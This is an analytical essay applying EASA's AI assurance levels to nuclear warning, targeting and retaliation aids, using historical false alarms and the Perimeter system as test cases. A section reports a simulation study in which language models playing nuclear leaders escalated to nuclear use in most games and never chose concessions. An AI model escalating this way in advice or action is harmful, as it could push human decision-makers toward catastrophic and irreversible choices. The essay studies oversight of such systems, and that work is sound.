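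This method works because the original table defines the correct answer for every input. A developer of a missile-warning classifier has no such table, because nobody can list every infrared scene of clouds, sunlight, fires and rocket launches that a satellite might record and label each one correctly. The method might help with a narrow calculation inside a warning system, such as estimating where a missile will land from a few measured quantities, but it would not certify the judgement that detected heat came from a missile.

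Newer EASA material keeps some form of limit but may loosen part of it. EASA told Halldale that the NPA deliberately sets boundaries, including "initially limiting the criticality level of AI systems" and barring safety-related systems from continuing to learn in operation. EASA did not tell Halldale the exact levels.

Proposed Issue 03 may loosen these requirements. *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), an unsigned essay on the draft's opening chapters, describes a new credit for "net safety benefit". Certification has traditionally considered what happens when a system fails, but not the accidents it might prevent. Under the reported proposal, an applicant who showed that an AI system made operations safer overall could have the system's required assurance level lowered by one step. An EASA governance board would judge each case. The credit would never apply to the most catastrophic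 failure conditions and could not lower the level below a set minimum.

If EASA adopted this and left the rest of the limit unchanged, an airborne component that started at B could drop to C and become acceptable. Some people in aviation would probably object. The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, told Halldale that regulators should certify AI to the same standards as any other system.

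A nuclear developer might well want to claim the credit, for instance by showing that a classifier produces fewer false alarms than current methods. This argument has some merit, because a better classifier could reduce the danger of war even if it sometimes failed. But the exclusion for catastrophic failures would block the claim if one of the remaining false alarms could contribute to a nuclear exchange. According to the essay, systems could also run in "shadow operations" to gather real-world data before anyone depends on them. This would help measure false alarms, but it would supply no examples of a real nuclear attack.

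### Two classifiers at level 1A

Suppose an air force buys two image classifiers. One examines photographs of an air base's service roads and flags cracks for a maintenance planner. The other examines infrared satellite data and flags possible missile launches for a warning officer. Both only report what they detect, and a person decides what to do, so an assessor might classify both as level 1A.

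If the road classifier makes a mistake, the planner sends somebody to inspect an undamaged road, or a truck hits a pothole. An assessor would probably put the classifier at level D or treat it as having no safety effect. EASA's limit would not rule it out, even if the model learned from unlabelled photographs. The developer would still have to describe the system, assess its safety and consider over-reliance, but could do so fairly briefly.

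The missile classifier has the same AI level as the road classifier, so EASA would ask for no more explanation to the user. This is odd, because the maintenance planner can go and look at the road, whereas the warning officer can only learn about the launch site through instruments.

An aid that detects attacks has to be rated at the highest level of criticality. A false detection could start a series of conferences, and if other evidence seemed to support it, or arrived too late to contradict it, a president could order a launch in response to an attack that had not happened. Aviation's highest severity class was written for the loss of an aircraft and the people on board. A nuclear war would be worse by several orders of magnitude, so any scale that puts a crash at the top has to put a contribution to nuclear war there too. The outcome is no less severe because a false detection would rarely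 lead to it.

The classifier could also miss a real launch. The president might then have fewer minutes to decide, or officers might dismiss a correct radar report. The consequences of a miss depend more on a country's strategy than those of a false warning do, since a president who never intended to launch before impact would lose less. But the false warning is enough to determine the assurance level.

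By this inference from EASA's civil rules, the missile classifier belongs at level A or its ground equivalent, which is outside what EASA would initially accept. Its low authority does not change this, because the limit depends only on criticality. The limit applies to components that learn from data. Conventional software can still qualify at the highest levels if its developers do the work those levels require, so the limit does not rule out all automation in warning centres.

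### What human review would have to achieve

The developer could reply that the classifier never acts alone. Officers examine its alerts, radars provide separate evidence, and in 1979 the people at the first conference stopped a false warning from going further. If people reliably catch the errors, the worst realistic result of a false detection is an unnecessary conference, so the assurance level should be lower.

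This is a serious argument, and aviation practice allows for it. When assessors rate the severity of a failure, they consider what they can reasonably expect the crew to notice and correct. EASA's September 2026 paper for the Asia-Pacific authorities applies a similar idea to the AI tools that approved organisations use. Such a tool may need no formal qualification if its outputs are "fully and independently verified". If people rely on an output in a safety-related activity without that verification, the tool needs qualification to match the risk. EASA was not writing about warning systems in operation, but whether the outputs are verified both fully and independently is a good test of the developer's reply.

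Full verification means that somebody checks every output on which others rely. This is feasible for alerts, since there should be few of them and officers already have a procedure for each. It is much harder to confirm that the aid was right not to raise an alert, because an officer would have to go through the sensor data without the aid, which would remove much of the reason for having it. Full verification therefore protects better against false warnings than against missed ones.

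Independent verification means that the reviewer has evidence that did not come through the classifier. Radar data can provide this if the radar has had time to detect the missile and separate software processes the data. If the developer later extends the aid to combine infrared and radar data in one picture, an officer who checks an alert against that picture is not verifying it independently, because the aid produced both.

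The reply also holds only if officers have time to check the aid and are willing to contradict it. This cannot be established from a design document because it depends on how officers behave.

At level 1A, EASA's scheme could also let a developer rely on human review in the safety assessment without equipping anyone to carry it out. The developer wants a lower assurance level on the grounds that the officer will catch mistakes, but EASA does not require the explanations that would help the officer catch them. An assessor could close this gap by letting review reduce a 1A aid's criticality only if the aid meets the explanation objectives of 1B and its developer tests the review with real officers under realistic time pressure.

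Even successful review might not be enough. Lowering the missile classifier from the equivalent of A to the equivalent of C would meet EASA's limit for aircraft but not the one for air traffic systems. The developer would have to show that a false detection could do no more than moderate harm in a process meant to inform a decision about nuclear war.

Giving the classifier a different job would be easier. Analysts could use the same model to sort recorded infrared data the next day, to find rocket tests or improve the training of warning officers. An error would waste some of their time. The AI level would still be 1A, but the criticality would be low enough that EASA's limit would not be a problem, as long as nobody connected the model to the live warning display.

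## Grading early warning and attack assessment aids

How much an officer can check depends on what data reaches the console and in what order. An infrared satellite can follow a missile only while its engines burn, which is a few minutes for an intercontinental missile. Ground radars detect the missile later, once it has climbed above their horizon, so until then officers have only the satellite data.

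### From a heat signal to an assessment

Saltini, Mishra and Reiner (2025), in *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications*, describe how the American system turns these signals into an alert. Satellites, radars and aircraft send data to central sites, where software searches for signs of a launch or a ballistic path. The software links successive detections into a track (a record of one object's movement) and classifies it. When the data pass a preset threshold, such as a minimum heat signal, the system automatically generates an alert and sends it over secure links to command centres such as the Pentagon's.

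Officers then compare the alert with data from other sensors to judge whether it is valid. Meanwhile, software calculates each missile's trajectory, likely impact point and time to impact, and checks the tracks against intelligence databases. The officers send their assessment to senior commanders and the president, including how confident they are that the attack is real.

Published accounts differ on how much evidence is needed to start this process. Saltini and colleagues write that an American alert requires detection by at least two independent sensor systems, but Hays suggests that the main infrared satellites alone might provide enough evidence to wake the president. Both could be right if officers wake the president on a satellite report but wait for radar before declaring an attack. The difference matters for grading because an officer who has only satellite data has nothing independent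 to compare with the aid's output.

For some attacks, the second kind of evidence might come late or not at all. The United States has closed its south-facing warning radars in Texas and Georgia, which Hays says leaves it more exposed to missiles from that direction. Hays also asks how much weight to give the lower-quality data from new, larger satellite constellations, which lack the nuclear certification of the established infrared satellites they are joining. A developer who trains a model to merge both sources into one track sets that weight in the software, and the officer looking at the track may not know what it is.

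### Public evidence of AI in warning

According to Hays, the first American missile warning radars filtered cluttered returns automatically, and by the 1970s satellites used automated recognition to tell missile exhaust from the background. Mishra and Reiner (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command, Control & Communications*, report that warning systems still use rule-based AI to identify a launch and its trajectory, and human operators then validate the result. They add that planners of nuclear systems have historically preferred software whose reasoning is transparent, predictable and verifiable.

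The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence, and Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (2025) gives a similar picture. It summarises a workshop that February where 30 specialists discussed where AI is already in use. They said that older, rule-based AI was used mainly in early warning and signal processing. They thought the United States was probably exploring machine learning, but it was unclear whether the country was considering generative AI, which produces new text or images.

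The participants counted early warning among the lower-stakes uses of AI, at least where rule-based software merges streams of data. This seems too relaxed, given what a false detection could set off. The participants worried more when they considered generative AI.

Most public evidence of machine learning in American early warning concerns projects in development. Agahi (2026), in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, reports that in 2024 the contractor Northrop Grumman was developing software for the US Space Force to reduce false missile tracks. The software uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to assess whether it is likely to be a missile. In September 2026, the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit announced plans for technology that would combine satellite, radar and other intelligence data and find connections that analysts might miss.

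NORAD already uses a tool called Pathfinder. Mishra and Reiner, citing a 2021 report, write that it combines data previously kept in separate systems from more than 300 military, commercial and government sensors. This does not establish that a learned model now classifies launches in the certified warning system.

Most of the evidence on China comes from technical and media reports. Saalman (2026), in *AI in Chinese, Indian and US Nuclear Postures, Norms and Systems*, reports that a state missile manufacturer began work in 2015 on deep learning to recognise targets and on combining data from several radars. The Chinese air force's Early Warning Academy has reportedly worked on AI that predicts the course of hypersonic glide vehicles, which manoeuvre on the way to their targets. An official white paper from November 2025 lists strategic early warning among the capabilities China wants for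 its nuclear forces, but China publishes little about how its warning system works.

India publishes even less. Saalman notes that a 2022 report by India's Department of Defence Production covers a wide range of military AI but never uses the word "nuclear". The survey does not include Russia, although the Soviet warning system produced one of the best-known false alarms.

### Four versions of a warning aid

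The levels below are inferences from EASA's published criteria, on the assumption that each aid contains machine learning. The warning officer's high-level task is to judge whether an alert is valid, and the assessment officer's is to describe the attack and say how certain it is.

| Aid | Inferred level | What would raise the level |
|---|---|---|
| Background filter that nobody sees | 0, or 1A if in doubt | Removing alarms that an officer would otherwise have judged |
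| Flagged track on a display | 1A | Labels that match the officer's choices one for one |
| Recommendation to declare an alarm valid or false | 1B | Carrying out the recommendation automatically |
| Automatic discarding or forwarding of alarms | 2A or higher | Leaving the officer unable to stop each step |
| Estimated impact points | 1A | Using the estimate to choose a procedure |
| Stated confidence | 1A | A threshold that starts a procedure |
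| Summary written by a language model | 1A if limited to facts, otherwise 1B | Sending it on without an officer's approval |
| Recommended judgement on the attack | 1B | Sending it on without an officer's approval |

The background filter might be a neural network that removes glare from infrared images before the tracking software receives them. It has no direct user, but it affects decisions. If it erases a bright spot that was really a missile, the officer never gets an alert to judge. The filter could stay at Level 0 if it only did something like compress images for the archive. Otherwise, the cautious grade is 1A.

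The clearest case is an aid that marks a tracked object on the display as a probable missile and leaves the officer to decide whether the alert is valid. Like the visual landing system, it only adds to the information a person has, so it is Level 1A.

A recommendation to declare the alarm valid or false is 1B because it supports a choice, even if only between two options. But a developer could turn the recommendation back into a 1A label by changing a few words. If the officer can only declare an alarm valid or false, and the display can only mark a track "missile" or "not missile", each label corresponds to one of the officer's choices, so an assessor should treat it as a recommendation. A 1A classification would be easier to defend for a display that gave the object's speed, brightness and altitude and showed which past launches it resembled, since the officer would still have to draw the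 conclusion.

Automatic forwarding takes the aid to Level 2, where the officer must be able to intervene in everything it decides or does. An aid that held each alarm on the screen for 20 seconds, with a button to stop it, could meet that condition if the officer could realistically judge the alarm in that time. An aid that sent the alarm immediately would not, because the recipients could read it before the officer corrected it. If the officer could intervene only after a safety alert, the aid would be closer to Level 3A.

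The threshold alerts that Saltini and colleagues describe already work somewhat like this. If a learned model decided when to send them, the process would be at least level 2A. Replacing only the threshold with a neural network would give the model authority to alert other command posts, even if a developer described the change as better signal processing.

Automatic discarding of alarms is harder to grade. If an officer can see and restore each rejected alarm, the officer still has the oversight that 2A requires. If the aid deletes alarms without showing them to anyone, no end user oversees that function, and the grade could be as high as 3B. The background filter can also remove a real launch without anyone noticing, yet it is graded 0 or 1A.

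The difference comes from the rule against splitting tasks, which exempts functions the end user is not meant to oversee. The applicant's own concept of operations determines which functions those are. A developer could therefore move the discarding step earlier in processing, describe it as filtering and claim a much lower level. One way to prevent this would be to ask whether an officer would have judged the item if the software had not removed it. If so, the software has taken over part of the officer's task, regardless of when the step occurs.

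### Four attack assessment aids

Estimated impact points are 1A because they are predictions. For an ordinary ballistic missile, conventional software can calculate them from the laws of motion, and an aid that did only this would have no AI level under Issue 02. Machine learning is more likely to be used for glide vehicles, because they can turn. A model that predicted a glide vehicle's target would still be 1A, but the officer would need to see how wide the range of possible targets was, because a single point on a map could make the prediction look more certain than it is.

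The level could rise if the impact estimate did more than inform the officers. If it determined which checklist they opened, for example one for an attack on missile silos, it would be 1B by analogy with EASA's aid for spacing arriving aircraft.

A language model could write the summary that an officer reads to the conference. If it only turned a table of tracks into a paragraph, it would be organising information, which is 1A. But a model that can write freely can also interpret the attack, by writing that it "appears limited", or recommend a course of action, by writing that commanders "should await radar confirmation". EASA grades a system by its full capability, so the model should be 1B unless its developer can show that it will not recommend anything. This would be much easier to show if the model only filled in numbers and places in a fixed template.

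Issue 02 may not cover language models, because developers commonly refine them through reinforcement learning, which EASA addresses only in Proposed Issue 03.

An aid that recommends a judgement, such as "assess as a real attack, high confidence", is level 1B. The officer can reject the recommendation, and nothing happens until the officer reports. The aid would be 2A if it entered the judgement in the assessment automatically and let the officer remove it.

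The 1B grade is a poor guide to how dangerous the recommendation could be. Hays sorts possible uses of AI in NC3 by risk. His highest category, for uses that could have catastrophic or irreversible consequences, includes crisis decision support whose recommendations people treat as authoritative under time pressure. It also includes nuclear strikes without human authorisation. These two uses would be at opposite ends of EASA's scale.

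### When a confidence figure starts a procedure

An aid that only displays a confidence figure can still determine what the officer does. The figure looks like information for the officer to take into account along with everything else, but command centres work from checklists. Suppose a checklist requires the officer to call a conference whenever the figure passes 90 per cent. If the aid displays "93 per cent", the officer must call one.

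Read literally, Issue 02 still places the aid at 1A, because the aid supports information analysis and a person carries out the action. A developer could add that the decision belongs to the commanders who chose 90 per cent, since the aid applies a policy that people wrote.

That is a reasonable defence of thresholds on physical measurements. If the rule is to call a conference when a heat source exceeds a certain brightness, the commanders know what they have chosen, and the officer can check the brightness. A model's confidence, by contrast, is already a judgement about what the evidence means, so even when the commanders set the threshold, the model's assessment determines in each case whether the evidence meets it.

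The confidence figure is also easy to misunderstand. If one in every million heat signals comes from a real attack, a classifier that flags 99 per cent of attacks and one in every thousand harmless signals will flag about a thousand harmless signals for each real attack. The chance that a flagged signal is an attack is then only about one in a thousand. But if half the examples in the classifier's training data were launches, it could report more than 99 per cent confidence for the same signal, because the training data would not reflect how rare attacks are.

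A second sensor helps a great deal if its errors are independent of the first's. With the same invented error rates, a radar that also flagged the object would raise the chance of a real attack to about one half. If the radar data passed through the same faulty software, the second flag might add almost no evidence. A confidence figure for the combined track would have to account for whether the errors were independent, and the officer would need to know whether it did.

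The grade should depend on whether the officer may decline to follow the checklist. If an officer who sees 93 per cent and finds a reason to doubt it may choose not to call the conference, the figure works as a recommendation and the aid is 1B. If the officer has to call the conference, the aid has made the decision and the officer carries it out.

EASA's table has no row for a person carrying out a machine's decision, though 2A covers the reverse. The rule on doubtful cases suggests at least 2A. Even that is lenient, because 2A assumes that the user can override the system, and this officer cannot. The developer could bring the aid back to 1B without changing the software, by rewriting the checklist so that a high figure required the officer to consider a conference and record the reasons for holding one or not.

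EASA notes that a model's estimates of its own uncertainty can feed functions that monitor the model, and the landing system can switch off its guidance when it is too uncertain. In a warning centre, a high confidence figure would instead prompt people to take further action, so an error in it could start an escalation.

### The false alarms of 1979, 1980 and 1983

Three Cold War false alarms test these gradings. The systems involved used conventional software and electronics, so none would have an AI level under Issue 02. One can still ask what level each would have had if a learned model had produced the same output, and whether that level would have helped anyone foresee the problem.

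On 9 November 1979, displays at NORAD, the Pentagon and other command posts showed a massive Soviet missile attack. Data from a training exercise had entered the live warning system. Officers checked with the satellites and radars, which had detected no launches, and judged the warning false within minutes. By then, fighter aircraft and the president's airborne command post had taken off, though the president was not aboard.

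The output would have been 1A if the system had only displayed it as a set of tracks. But the system also sent it to several command posts at once, before an officer had judged it, which would make it at least 2A. The higher grade would have usefully drawn attention to the automatic forwarding. It would not have revealed that exercise data could reach the live displays, because that was a fault in how engineers had separated testing from operations, which the AI level does not measure.

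On 3 June 1980, the warning display at Strategic Air Command, which then ran the American bombers and land-based missiles, showed two missiles fired from submarines. The number grew and kept changing. Bomber crews started their engines. The command's officers contacted NORAD, whose sensors showed no sign of an attack, and displays at different command posts showed conflicting information. A faulty computer chip in communications equipment had caused the alarm. The equipment constantly sent test messages with zeros where the number of missiles would go, and the chip had been inserting twos. The fault caused another false alarm three days later.

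The level would not have helped in this case. The communications equipment had no direct user and made no decisions, so a learned component doing the same job would probably have been Level 0. To notice the danger, an assessor would have had to ask what could happen if the equipment sent a wrong number, which is a question about criticality.

On 26 September 1983, a new Soviet satellite system reported the launch of an American missile, then four more. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, later said that the computer gave the warning its highest reliability rating. He asked the operators watching the satellite's images, and they could see no missile. Ground radars could not yet have detected one. Petrov thought the United States would hardly start a war with five missiles, and he did not fully trust the new system. He reported a false alarm, and the radars later found nothing. The satellite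 had apparently mistaken sunlight reflected from high clouds for missile exhaust.

The launch reports would have been 1A, or 1B if the reliability rating prompted a particular response. By Petrov's account, the system also alerted the General Staff automatically once it detected several launches, which would make it at least 2A. Grading would have exposed the same automatic alerting in the American system in 1979, but it mattered more in the Soviet case because the General Staff received the warning before Petrov had given his judgement.

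The rest of EASA's method might have helped more than the authority level. EASA asks developers to define the conditions, and combinations of conditions, in which a system has to work, and to assess what happens outside them. Sunlight, cloud and the satellite's position caused the false alarm only in combination. A developer who examined each one separately could have missed the problem, though even a more careful analysis in the early 1980s might not have found it.

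The reliability rating is also an example of a confidence figure that adds no independent evidence. The computer had checked the signal in several ways, but all the checks used data from the same satellite. Petrov's visual operators only partly solved this problem, because they looked at images from that satellite too. His strongest evidence was his knowledge of how a nuclear war would probably start, which did not come from any sensor.

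In each case, people found the error because they had information that did not depend on the faulty part. In 1979 they could check the sensors, and in 1980 they could telephone another command post. Petrov had the images and his own understanding of strategy. EASA's levels do not record whether a person has this kind of information. An assessor could add it to the grade to distinguish "1A with independent sensor data" from "1A without independent data".

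### Better detection and less time

The case for AI in early warning is strongest for errors like the one in 1983. Agahi suggests that an aid could compare the infrared signature of a suspected launch with those of known missiles, and a classifier trained to recognize sunlit clouds might have rejected all five reports. According to Hays, developers are already exploring AI to distinguish missiles from space debris and solar reflections.

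Even moderate improvements could matter. In the invented example above, the satellite and the radar each flagged one harmless signal in a thousand, and an attack reported by both had an even chance of being real. If each flagged only one in ten thousand, that chance would rise to about 99 per cent, as long as their errors remained independent. Fewer false tracks would also give officers more time for the tracks that deserved attention.

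A better classifier would not have prevented the other two false alarms, however. The exercise data of 1979 were supposed to look like a Soviet attack, so an excellent classifier would have identified them as one. In 1980 the sensors had correctly detected nothing, and the error arose afterwards. Agahi also proposes using AI to spot unusual readings that suggest faulty equipment, which might have caught the changing numbers, but a conventional error check on the messages could have caught them too. The 1980 alarm illustrates why the Federation of American Scientists recommends comparing AI with simpler upgrades and changes in doctrine before adopting it.

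The main argument against faster warning is that it could leave people less time to think. Participants in the federation's workshop worried that AI intended to give leaders more time to decide might give them less, because quick analyses would encourage them to decide quickly. Hays warns that automation could lead officers to bypass the sensors that would corroborate the first report. He compares this with the case of the USS *Vincennes*, the American cruiser that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988.

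Chinese analysts have made both arguments. Saalman describes a 2022 article in which an academic at Dalian Maritime University expected AI to make early warning more reliable and so reduce misjudgement. A former head of a Chinese research centre on cyberspace governance argued instead that opaque AI in nuclear control systems would complicate decisions and make people doubt its output in an emergency.

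A better satellite classifier can identify a launch sooner, but radar still can't detect the missile until it rises above the radar's horizon. The earlier alert therefore lengthens the period in which officers have a high-confidence report from one kind of sensor and no radar data to compare it with. They could use that time to prepare, check the satellite and bring more people into the conference, but they could also start treating the classifier's report as enough without radar confirmation.

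The benefit of better detection therefore depends on rules about what people may do before radar evidence arrives. Commanders could allow a satellite classification to start the first conference but require radar evidence before anyone moved to a missile attack conference. This would keep most of the advantage of early detection and work reasonably well for missiles that take half an hour to arrive. For a missile fired from a submarine near the coast, waiting for radar could use up most of the warning time, and commanders would have to choose between acting on the classifier alone and risking being unable to respond before impact.

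Leaders could also gain time without AI. The workshop participants pointed out several ways to create decision time, some less risky than others. A president who did not plan to launch before the warheads landed would have less need for a fast answer from the warning system, and officers could wait for radar data.

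## Grading planning, targeting and retaliation systems

A warning officer's report of incoming missiles is either right or wrong, but ranking strikes also involves judging what matters most, so no sensor can confirm that a planning aid has ranked them correctly.

### Planning in peacetime and in a crisis

Little is public about how deliberate (peacetime) planning works in detail. In outline, planners start from political guidance on what the forces should achieve, a list of possible targets and the weapons available. They match weapons to targets and work out routes and timing, partly so that one warhead's explosion does not destroy another on its way to a nearby target. This produces a set of prepared options for the president. According to Saltini and colleagues, the traditional calculations use fixed flight profiles and predetermined logistics. Planners have time to repeat the calculations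 and argue about the results.

In a crisis, planners revise this work as events change, which Saltini and colleagues call adaptive targeting. Its inputs are a database of targets, new satellite images and intelligence reports, the output of the warning system, and automated reports on which of the country's own forces are ready. Software ranks the targets by threat, importance and position, weighs each new target against those already waiting, and may reassign a target to a different weapon. Commanders can also run "what-if" simulations. Officers review the resulting target list and a set of options with their likely consequences. Once a person has decided, other software composes the authenticated order and networks carry the new targeting data to ships, aircraft and silos. After a strike, satellites and aircraft record the damage, and planning begins again with that information. Much of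 this account is inference from open documents, and it mixes existing functions with ones that AI might improve.

The case for using AI here is that people could not keep track of a nuclear war. Pranay Vaddi, a former senior director for arms control at the US National Security Council, suggests in ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI* that an aid could point out which targets matter less for the president's objective and which ones other weapons have already destroyed. An aid might also reduce the number of weapons used, since the United States might fire two or three warheads to be sure of hitting a mobile missile launcher if it had only an old position for the launcher.

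### Four planning aids

The levels below are inferences, on the same assumptions as those for the warning aids.

| Aid | Inferred level | What would change the level |
|---|---|---|
| Target analysis | 1A | Ranking targets for attack (1B) |
| Generating and ranking options | 1B | Putting the top option into the plan automatically (2A or higher) |
| Retargeting weapons or preparing messages after a person has chosen | 2A, or 1B on the looser reading | Leaving the person unable to stop it (3A or higher) |
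| Replanning in which system and planner reallocate tasks | 2B | Fixing the division of tasks in advance (2A) |

A model that compares satellite images and reports that a launcher has left its garage is analysing information, which is Level 1A. If it also ranks that launcher third on a list of targets, it is supporting a decision, which is Level 1B.

Saltini and colleagues write that an adaptive targeting system "automatically adjusts the target priority list" when it detects changes, and that officers approve changes before anyone carries them out. The system's level depends on how the list is used before that approval. If planners read the list and then assign the weapons themselves, the system is 1B. If the software reassigns weapons whenever the order changes, and planners can only reverse this afterwards, it is at least 2A.

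EASA's text leaves some cases ambiguous, including software that prepares a message after the president has chosen. The looser grade, 1B, is easiest to defend when the software fills in a draft and a person reads it before releasing it. Retargeting is harder to fit into 1B because it takes a long series of steps, such as choosing a missile, calculating its flight and retiming other strikes.

A 2B aid would share the work more flexibly. Suppose the system normally plans bomber routes while a human planner handles submarine targets. If an attack destroys several airfields, the planner might take over the bomber routes and give the submarine targets to the system. Both try to keep the same plan workable, and either can propose a new division of tasks.

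Vaddi also describes an arrangement that is easy to grade too low, in which a president approves "option 1A" (Vaddi's label for a war plan, not EASA's level) and autonomous weapons already in the region then find and strike their targets without further approval. No American nuclear delivery system works this way now; Vaddi is looking roughly 30 years ahead. The software that proposed the option might be only 1B, but the weapons would decide on individual strikes. They would be 3A if a commander could stop them only after an alert, and 3B if nobody could stop them at all. A developer might avoid those grades by defining the high-level task as "approve an option", which a person does, even though the task that matters is carrying out the attack.

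Chris McGuire, who worked on nuclear and AI policy at the State Department and the White House, says in the same conversation that a human must make the first decision to use nuclear weapons. He expects commanders to delegate many later decisions, possibly to AI, although for now he would also rule out fully autonomous nuclear weapons. EASA's scale has no separate category for the first use of a weapon, so an assessor would have to grade the first decision and the later ones as different tasks to keep McGuire's distinction.

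### Cutting twenty options to three

An aid that presents only some of the options is still level 1B, even though for a president with ten minutes to decide, which options are presented may matter more than the final choice among them.

Suppose an enemy has attacked a military base, planners have 20 feasible responses, and the president has time to hear three. A decision aid scores each response from 0 to 10 for damage to the enemy's forces and for lives spared, then presents the three with the highest weighted totals. The table gives invented scores for five of the responses. The other 15 score no more than 5 on either criterion and never reach the top three.

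| Response | Damage | Lives spared | Total, weighted 70:30 | Total, weighted 40:60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large nuclear strike on missile forces | 9 | 1 | 6.6 | 4.2 |
| Smaller nuclear strike on missile silos | 8 | 3 | 6.5 | 5.0 |
| Single nuclear strike on a remote base | 6 | 5 | 5.7 | 5.4 |
| Conventional strike on the same base | 3 | 9 | 4.8 | 6.6 |
| Wait and gather evidence | 0 | 10 | 3.0 | 6.0 |

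If damage counts for 70 per cent, all three options on the shortlist are nuclear. A president who would have preferred the conventional strike may choose the single nuclear strike because it is the mildest option. The aid has then in effect decided that the response will be nuclear, leaving the president to decide only its size. If damage counts for 40 per cent, the shortlist is the conventional strike, waiting and the single nuclear strike. The EASA level is the same in both cases, as are the facts and the president.

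EASA's text on partial lists is clear, so an assessor cannot use the rule on doubtful cases to raise the grade, even though nobody approved the removal of the 17 other responses.

In EASA's defence, presidents have always chosen from short lists, and the staff who write them have preferences too. Nobody could compare 20 war plans in ten minutes. An aid with published weights might even be more transparent than a general who leaves out an option without saying so. But this works only if people can read the weights. A model that has learned to rank options from past exercises may have no such weights, and its developer may not know why it always ranks waiting last.

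The grade describes the authority of the end user, who for this aid is a planner. The planner may be able to see all 20 responses and put the conventional strike back, but the president sees only what the planner sends on. "Full authority" at 1B therefore doesn't cover the president, the only person who can order the use of nuclear weapons.

A developer could reduce the problem without changing the aid's EASA level. The aid could reserve one place on its list for a non-nuclear response and another for waiting, though this would leave less room to compare nuclear options. It could show the best response it left out and explain why, which would extend EASA's explanation objectives to options missing from the list. It could also repeat the ranking with different weights and warn the planner when the list changes. In the example, that warning would show that two of the three places depended on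 how much weight the aid gave to lives.

Timing also matters because planners who use the aid in peacetime have months to notice that an option is missing. If they don't, the option won't be ready when a president needs it.

### Language models as leaders in a simulated crisis

A language model could draft the options as well as rank them, so its tendencies might affect the list. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) studied how GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash behaved when playing the leaders of fictional nuclear powers. Each model played six games against each rival and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

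On every turn, each model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Both sides moved at the same time, choosing from 30 actions described in words, from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. To imitate accidents, the simulation sometimes replaced a nuclear-level action with a more extreme one, and only the side whose action was replaced knew that this was unintended.

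At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of the games, and 76 per cent reached threats of strategic nuclear attack. All-out nuclear war was rarer. Gemini chose it once. GPT-5.2 reached it twice, both times because the accident rule raised its choice from a lower step to the top one.

In games without a deadline, GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons 17 per cent of the time and lost every match against the other models. When there was a deadline, it used them every time and won 75 per cent of its matches. Payne cautions that the deadlines came with particular scenarios, so he cannot fully separate the effect of time pressure from the effect of the story.

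No model chose any of the eight concessions, which ranged from a minimal one to surrender. The most accommodating action any model took was to return to the starting position, which made up 6.9 per cent of choices.

The games' design probably encouraged some of this escalation. The side that took the more escalatory action generally gained territory, and a large enough lead won the game, so the rules gave a model playing to win incentives to escalate that a real leader would not have. The study also covered only 21 games, with no human players for comparison, and developers have since replaced all three models with newer ones.

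None of the models advised a human leader, so the simulation does not measure what happens when a model only suggests options. A model that never chooses a concession might still list several when a planner asks for a full range of options, and a president could reject whatever the model listed.

The results suggest what to test before using a model to shortlist options. The concessions were available in every game, so a developer should check whether they disappear when a model has to cut 20 options to three. The developer should also vary only the deadline, since a mention of time running out could move nuclear options up the list. Forecasts need testing too, because an aid that ranks options has to estimate how the enemy would respond. In one game, Gemini wrote that GPT-5.2's empty threats might be hiding a real strike, but it still predicted only a threat and lost.

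A more direct experiment would give experienced planners the same crisis and either all 20 options, a shortlist from a model, or a shortlist from human staff, then compare their choices.

### Perimeter

The Soviet Union's Perimeter system, often called the Dead Hand, is usually the first example given of automated retaliation. *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents* (Podvig, 2025) describes it as one of several ways to deliver a launch order if an attack destroyed the normal chain of command. Special command missiles would transmit the order directly to individual silos.

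In peacetime, Soviet nuclear forces were physically unable to carry out a launch order. If the warning system reported an attack, the leaders could issue a preliminary command, which connected the channels for a launch order without giving one. The General Staff would then normally wait for nuclear explosions on Soviet territory. The preliminary command also allowed a reserve command post to order a launch if it had confirmed nuclear explosions and established that both the leadership and the General Staff's central command post were gone.

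Writers disagree about whether a person or the Dead Hand system itself would order the final launch. Blair (1993), in *Russia's Doomsday Weapons*, wrote that the system could launch thousands of warheads automatically once the top commanders were dead. RAND, an American research organisation, likewise describes it as an automated system that allows a launch without real-time commands from national leaders, and lists a false indication of attack from it as one of three routes to accidental nuclear war. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, describe a system that automatically passed launch authority to a lower-level official. In 1992, one former Soviet general said that the system would launch the missiles automatically, while another said that the leadership had considered automatic triggers and rejected them as too dangerous.

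Podvig's account has the best evidence behind it. In an earlier note, *Dr. Strangelove meets reality* (2006), he published part of an internal Communist Party document from 1985. Its author, the official in charge of the military industry, complained that nobody had paid enough attention to a proposal for a fully automated retaliation system. He is unlikely to have complained if the country already had one. Podvig concludes that the idea lacked support and that the system never operated in an automatic mode. He also thinks that Blair's writing on the subject confuses launching missiles without action by the local crews, which was possible, with launching them without a human order. It is unknown how much freedom the operators of the reserve post had, and Russia may have changed the arrangements since.

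If a learned model performed Perimeter's automatic functions, its level would depend on that freedom:

- If the system checked the conditions, passed launch authority to the crew and let them judge whether to use it, it would be at least 2A.
- If the crew had orders to launch whenever the system reported that the conditions were met, they would be like the warning officer whose checklist requires a conference, and even 2A would be too lenient.
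- If the system launched unless the crew stopped it after an alert, it would be 3A.
- If nobody could stop it, it would be 3B.

The system therefore falls below 3A only if the crew in the bunker has the right to refuse and can find out what has happened outside.

EASA's levels might not apply to Perimeter, because nothing public suggests that it uses machine learning, and even under Proposed Issue 03 a short list of conditions about explosions and lost communications might count as conventional software. The exclusion makes sense in aviation, where other rules already cover conventional software. In nuclear command, however, a neural network that labels tracks on a screen would receive a level, while a simple program that could launch an arsenal would not. An assessor should ask who can decide and who can refuse, however the program is built.

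Assigning Perimeter a high EASA level would not settle whether it made war more likely. Valery Yarynich, who worked on the system, argued that it protected against hasty decisions. A leader who trusted it could wait to see whether a warning was real, because the country could still retaliate if an attack killed everyone in the Kremlin.

### Automated threats

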